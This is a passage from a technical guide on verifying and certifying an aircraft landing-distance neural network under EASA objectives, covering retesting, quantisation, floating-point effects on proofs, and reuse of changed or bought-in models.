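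The handover can itself cause a jump in the output. Suppose the landing network and a conventional formula differ by 60 metres at the handover point. A sudden switch would change the output by three times the 20-metre allowance. If the software blends the two outputs over a band five sensor errors wide, the handover adds at most 12 metres per sensor error. Handing over requires a trustworthy alternative, which a camera model usually lacks.

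### Why the repaired model needs new tests

Testing retrained models until one passes makes the result misleading, even if nobody trains on the failures. Suppose every retrained landing network has a violation rate of 0.1 per cent. Each has a 5 per cent chance of completing 3,000 random tests without a violation. If the team tries 20 networks, the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent, yet the team would report with "95 per cent confidence" that the rate is below 0.1 per cent.

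If the team learns only whether each network passed or failed, it can correct for repeated testing by dividing the failure probability η by the number of attempts. For 20 attempts, that takes about 6,000 tests instead of 3,000. The correction stops working once the team uses the failed inputs to choose the next repair, because the test is then no longer independent of the model. Diagnosis requires those inputs, so the practical solution is to diagnose with one set of tests and keep another that nobody looks at until the repair is complete.

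Reusing the test set is common even in research. Kaulen and colleagues tuned on the test set so that they could compare their results with earlier ones, but they called the practice "clearly problematic". When they tuned on a fifth of the training data instead, their results on CIFAR-10 were almost always worse, though having less data for training may explain some of the difference.

Le and Cao point out that choosing the best of several seeds after verification is also a form of tuning. They split their 100 test inputs in half and checked whether the same networks did well on both halves. The correlation was above 0.95 for the digits but as low as 0.31 for the Mars photographs, so a network chosen on one half could easily lose its advantage on the other.

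New stability tests take the landing team very little effort because they don't require correct distances. But for a camera model, new tests may require new flights, so the team should decide before the first test how many images to hold back for later attempts.

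## Checking again after conversion, reuse or change

The landing network passes its tests on a workstation, but the aircraft will carry a converted copy, the inference model, on a smaller computer with its own software and arithmetic. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that differences between the two environments can introduce subtle discrepancies. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, call preserving performance guarantees from one environment to the other a fundamental requirement. A stability result for the trained model f therefore doesn't cover the inference model h until someone bounds how far h can differ from f.

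### What conversion changes

EASA divides the implementation of a trained network into three steps. Engineers first remove the parts needed only for training, and often change the network's file format. They then optimise it for the target computer, and finally build it into software or hardware. In principle the first step doesn't change any outputs, but the other two often do.

Quantisation stores numbers with fewer bits. If 8 bits represent every landing distance from 506 to 1,806 metres, the 256 values are 5.1 metres apart, so rounding alone can move the output by about 2.5 metres. A gradient-guided search no longer works on the rounded output. Pruning deletes weights or units that seem to contribute little. It can delete a unit that switches on only in a strong tailwind, because that unit contributes little on average even though it matters a great deal at the fast corner.

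Other changes are less visible. A compiler may merge a multiplication and an addition into one operation that rounds once instead of twice. Mathematical libraries compute the same layer with different methods, such as the Winograd algorithm, which needs fewer multiplications. Parallel hardware may add the same numbers in a different order.

At this stage EASA allows only optimisations that don't affect the model's behaviour or performance, within tolerances that the applicant sets under objective IMP-01. Its examples are the choice of arithmetic and the Winograd algorithm. Any optimisation with a larger effect goes back to the learning process, so that the verification of the trained model covers it. Teams should therefore do heavy pruning or coarse quantisation before the LM-12 check, so they test the network in nearly the form that will fly.

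### Carrying a stability result over

Suppose the trained model's output changes by at most C when the input changes by less than δ, and the inference model never differs from the trained model by more than D. Then

‖h(x′) − h(x)‖ ≤ ‖h(x′) − f(x′)‖ + ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ + ‖f(x) − h(x)‖ ≤ C + 2D

If C is 100 metres and D is 5 metres, the inference model's output changes by at most 110 metres. D counts twice because conversion may raise one output and lower the other.

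This uses up part of the tolerance. At the fast corner the tolerance is 128 metres and even a perfect trained model shifts by 108 metres, so D has to stay below 10 metres. If the repaired network shifts by 116 metres, D has to stay below 6 metres. Choosing D first and verifying the trained model against ε − 2D is easier than finding out after conversion that no margin is left.

The bound can be pessimistic. For example, a conversion that lowers every output by 5 metres doesn't affect stability, though it makes the estimates less safe. For a display that shows "long enough" or "too short", D also widens the abstention band. Around a 1,200-metre runway, the band for an exact calculation ran from 1,112 to 1,288 metres. If D is 5 metres, it must run from 1,107 to 1,293 metres.

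### Why the test set does not establish D

The bound requires D to hold at every input in the ODD. If the two models never differ by more than 5 metres on 3,000 independent test landings, the team still can't rule out larger differences on up to 0.1 per cent of such landings.

Converting a network to fixed-point arithmetic, which small computers often use, can change its output by a large amount without the test set revealing it. Each stored quantity has a fixed range, which engineers commonly choose by running sample landings through the network. Suppose one hidden unit carries the ground speed, and no sample landing exceeds 80 m/s, so they set the unit's limit there. At the fast corner the ground speed is 85 m/s, but the unit stores 80, and the output is 1,600 metres instead of 1,806. The outputs before and after conversion differ by 206 metres at that corner, but they are almost identical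 on every test landing.

A stability test of the inference model wouldn't catch this error either. The output is flat above 80 m/s, so the network would pass with a very good ratio. If the processor instead wrapped overflowing numbers round to the bottom of their range, the output would jump, and the test would catch the error if it searched near the jump.

There are better ways to establish D. For a small network, an engineer can add up the rounding errors by hand. The small network from the interval example subtracts one hidden unit from another, and its output changes by less than 0.2 when each input changes by less than 0.1. If the target computer rounds each hidden unit's value to the nearest 0.01, each value is wrong by at most 0.005 and the output by at most 0.01. The converted network's output therefore changes by less than 0.22, which is within the tolerance of 0.3. In a deep network,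 later layers can amplify each rounding error, so the sum grows quickly. A verifier can then analyse the trained and converted networks as a pair, feeding both the same input and bounding the difference between their outputs.

Sometimes the team can do without D and check the inference model on every possible input. If airspeed and headwind arrive as 8-bit numbers, the network has only 65,536 possible inputs. At a millisecond each, the team can run them all in about 66 seconds, then compare the output for each input with the outputs for the 1,100 or so inputs within sensor error of it. If the arithmetic is repeatable, this establishes whether the network is stable. Eight such numbers would give 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs, so the method works only for very small models.

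### When rounding breaks a proof

Many verifiers model the network as if it calculated with exact real numbers. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that this can make a proof false. They trained small image classifiers on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, and verified them with MIPVerify, a mixed-integer verifier that is complete in theory. They then looked for images for which its proofs failed when the same network ran in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic.

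Their search had three steps.

1. Darken a natural image to the point where the verifier can only just prove it stable. Darkening it by another ten-millionth would make the proof fail.
2. Ask the verifier for the permitted perturbation that brings the network closest to changing its answer.
3. Alter small patches of that perturbed image at random, by at most 0.0000002 on a brightness scale of 0 to 1, and keep any alteration that brings the answer closer to changing.

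They tried 32 images from each dataset on five implementations of the same layers, 320 cases in all, and broke the proof in 82.

| Implementation | Digits: proofs broken out of 32 | CIFAR-10: proofs broken out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Ordinary processor, default method | 3 | 12 |
| Graphics processor, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| Graphics processor, standard library method | 3 | 6 |
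| Graphics processor, Winograd | 7 | 25 |

The Winograd implementation failed in half of its cases, and the other four implementations failed in about a fifth of theirs. The proofs therefore failed most often for an optimisation that EASA lists as allowable. In 18 of the 82 cases, the third step was unnecessary because the verifier's own worst image already changed the answer.

These images are extremely contrived. They lie where the proof holds by a tiny margin, and random sensor noise would almost never produce them. For a network that outputs metres, engineers can also calculate the rounding error and compare it with the margin. Near 1,806, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 0.0001 apart, and a sum of 1,000 terms whose sizes total 10,000 metres has a rounding error of at most about 0.6 metres. That is harmless if the proof has a margin of 12 metres. But in bfloat16, a 16-bit format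 that some AI hardware uses, neighbouring numbers near 1,806 are 8 metres apart, so the last rounding alone can add up to 4 metres of error.

Jia and Rinard reject the fix of proving stability for a perturbation of 0.1 and claiming it only for 0.09999. An arbitrary margin like this guarantees nothing, since the true error may be larger. A margin calculated from the arithmetic of the actual target computer avoids this problem, but it has to be recalculated whenever that arithmetic changes.

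Looser methods were less fragile. CROWN proved 29 of the 32 original digit images stable but none of the darkened ones, because its bounds are too wide to prove stability at the very edge. Its proofs failed only when Jia and Rinard built a network whose deciding unit stays at exactly zero in real arithmetic but becomes slightly positive through rounding. They found failures on all five implementations, and they also describe how to scale the scores to make the trick look less suspicious. This matters when the network comes from a supplier whom the developer has no particular reason to trust.

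The most rigorous remedy would be to use exact arithmetic in both the verifier and the network, but Jia and Rinard knew of no deep-learning library that offered it. A more practical remedy is for the verifier to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the computed result always falls between them. This works only for the implementation the verifier has modelled. Jia and Rinard therefore recommend that each verifier come with a statement of which implementations its proofs cover, and an applicant should ask for that statement.

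### Arithmetic that varies from run to run

In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 is 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 is 1. Representable numbers of that size are 8 apart, so the first calculation loses the 1. If a parallel processor adds terms in whatever order they become ready, the same input can give different outputs on different runs, and training can be unrepeatable for the same reason. Some libraries also choose a routine based on how many inputs they process together, so a detector may score an image differently in a batch than on its own.

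The inference model is then no longer a fixed function, although the definition of stability assumes one. The bound still holds if every run stays within D of the trained model. Two runs on inputs less than δ apart then differ by at most C + 2D, and two runs on the same input differ by at most 2D. Running each input once samples only one of its possible outputs, so the team should repeat its worst cases many times under the processor load expected in flight.

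In a camera model, such variation can decide whether a borderline detection appears on the display. Jia and Rinard changed a single pixel by up to a millionth and found that rounding made the scores fluctuate irregularly, even though no unit had switched on or off.

EASA expects its existing hardware guidance to cover several kinds of custom chip, but says that graphics processors will need their own guidance, partly because of these processors' "non-deterministic pipelining". The 2024 edition of the report by Cima and colleagues includes an appendix on using graphics processors.

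Quantisation can make a network differ from the trained model, but it can also remove the variation. In the scheme that Jia and Rinard suggest, every unit's output is a multiple of a step s₀ and every weight is a multiple of a step s₁, so any exact sum of their products is a multiple of s₀s₁. If the implementation's error is at most E, and s₀s₁ is greater than 2E, rounding to the nearest multiple recovers the exact answer. With both steps at 1/16, the multiples are about 0.004 apart, so rounding removes an error of 0.001. The order of addition no longer affects the result, and the verifier and the aircraft compute the same function.

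A quantised network is a different function from the original, so its stability needs its own proof. That proof can be hard to find even when the arithmetic is exact. In the 2026 verification competition, the winning tool proved none of the 45 checks on traffic-sign classifiers with binary weights, the most extreme form of quantisation, but it found counterexamples to 36 and left nine unsettled.

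### What EASA asks of the inference model

Three objectives deal with the transition. Under IMP-06, the applicant lists the properties the model must keep, then verifies that no conversion, optimisation or implementation step has harmed them. EASA expects this to require specific methods, such as formal methods. Under IMP-07, the applicant identifies differences between the training platform and the platform used to verify the inference model, such as different mathematical libraries, and assesses their effect. Finally, under IMP-09, the applicant repeats the stability check.

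A developer can connect IMP-06, IMP-07 and IMP-09 through D. The IMP-06 work establishes D, the IMP-07 analysis explains where it comes from, and the developer can then use C + 2D < ε as an argument for IMP-09. In its introduction to this stage, EASA also mentions running the same test data and getting the same results as a way to show that properties have been preserved. That is reasonable for average accuracy, but for stability it has the same weakness as the 3,000 test landings.

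Alternatively, the applicant can verify everything on the target computer, in which case IMP-07 doesn't apply. This is clearly the better choice for the landing network, because its stability tests take only minutes. A large vision model may run too slowly on its target for millions of tests, which makes the argument through D more attractive.

### Four kinds of change

An approved model is usually converted, reused or changed later. EASA distinguishes four kinds of change and lists what applies again for each objective. "Credit" below means that the applicant can rely on the earlier project's records.

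| Objective | Installation (such as a new airport) | Application (a new function) | Development environment (such as new training software) | Inference platform (a new target computer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA-03, the ODD | Applies | Applies | Credit | Credit |
| DM-01, data collection | Applies | Applies | Credit | Credit |
| LM-02, metrics and limits | Credit | Applies | Applies | Credit |
| LM-11, stability of the learning algorithm | Applies | Applies | Applies | Credit |
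| LM-12, stability of the trained model | Applies | Applies | Applies | Credit |
| IMP-01, including conversion tolerances | Credit | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| IMP-06, IMP-07 and IMP-09 | Applies | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| LM-16 and IMP-12, confirming completeness | Applies | Applies | Applies | Applies |

The last column, where only the aircraft's computer changes, shows the difference between the trained model and the inference model most clearly. No change to LM-12 is expected, but IMP-09 applies again, which makes sense because the trained model is the same function as before and only its converted copy is new. The credit for LM-12 ends if the new computer needs coarser arithmetic that alters the model's behaviour, because EASA sends such an optimisation back to the learning process.

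According to Bezzecchi and colleagues' summary of the last two columns, a change of platform or development environment requires an impact analysis, and the earlier certification does not carry over automatically. The table comes from Issue 02, so the final Issue 03 could change it.

### Moving a model to another airport

Suppose the landing network is approved for one airport and an operator wants to use it at a second airport, where tailwinds reach 7 m/s instead of 5. Under DA-03, the headwind range becomes −7 to 15 m/s, the top ground speed rises to 87 m/s and the longest distance rises to 1,892 metres. The data objectives apply too, so the team collects and labels landings with tailwinds between 5 and 7 m/s.

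The team should check the table's assumption that a change of installation brings new boundaries but no new parameters before relying on it. If the second runway slopes downhill by 1 per cent, gravity reduces deceleration by about 0.1 m/s², and a landing at 85 m/s needs 1,899 metres instead of 1,806. The network has no input for slope, so its estimate would be 93 metres too short, and no stability check on airspeed and wind would reveal the error.

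Taking credit for LM-02 is also risky. If the second airport's wind sensor has an error of ±2 m/s instead of ±1.5 m/s, the combined error is 3 m/s. At a ground speed of 87 m/s, this shifts the correct distance by 133 metres, which is more than the 130 metres the old formula allows. Even a perfect model would fail, so the team has to revisit δ and ε regardless of the table.

If the sensors and runway are equivalent, the team next decides whether to retrain. If it keeps the old weights, it can reuse its stability proof and add only the new strip of the ODD. With cells one-sixth as wide as the sensor errors, this adds 960 cells to the original 9,600 and takes about ten seconds. For LM-11, the team can test the new conditions on the models left over from its earlier retraining experiments and see how much they disagree, so those models are worth keeping. If they disagree badly, or the old network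 fails in the strip, the team has to retrain. It then can't reuse any of the old proof, because retraining can change the output anywhere in the ODD.

The implementation objectives apply in either case, even if the file on the aircraft is identical, because a fixed-point range that was just wide enough for 85 m/s can overflow at 87 m/s.

### A higher assurance level

A new safety assessment may also require a higher assurance level for an unchanged model. The applicant then works out which additional objectives apply and uses existing records where they suffice. EASA accepts reverse engineering as a way to produce missing records. A team can test the stability of a frozen model at any time, but it can't reconstruct a retraining analysis if nobody kept the training data.

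### Bought-in and fine-tuned models

A developer who buys a finished model usually can't repeat its training. EASA first asks for an impact assessment (RU-01), which compares the model's intended behaviour, ODD and performance with those of the new application, and checks whether the model's documentation is adequate. The buyer also has to deactivate unused functions (RU-03) and assemble its own test data.

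If the buyer still has to convert the supplier's model, LM-12 applies in full. If the supplier delivers an inference model already verified on a target platform, LM-12 does not apply, and the buyer's evidence of stability over its own ODD comes from IMP-09. LM-02 does not apply in either case, but both checks need δ and ε. The sensible place to specify these values is in the requirements for the machine-learning component as a whole, which the buyer has to write anyway under DA-02.

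For LM-11 the buyer may rely on the supplier's documents. If these are insufficient, the objective applies to the buyer, who can't meet it alone. The buyer would have to persuade the supplier to do the retraining or choose another model, so it should ask about this before signing the contract. The documents should give the number of runs, what changed between them and how far individual outputs moved, not just state that training is stable. Even then, the supplier measured the variation on its own data. A few versions of the model trained with other seeds would be more useful, because the buyer could compare them over its own ODD.

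Fine-tuning falls under stricter rules. EASA applies LM-01 to LM-15 to the fine-tuned model and, unlike for a bought-in model, doesn't mention credit from the supplier's documents for LM-11. Since the developer can repeat only the fine-tuning, the most defensible reading is to treat the pre-trained weights as a fixed starting point and attach whatever the supplier can document about how they were produced. The exact version of those weights should then be under configuration control. If the developer adopts a new version from the supplier, both the retraining analysis and the stability check on the fine-tuned model have to start again.
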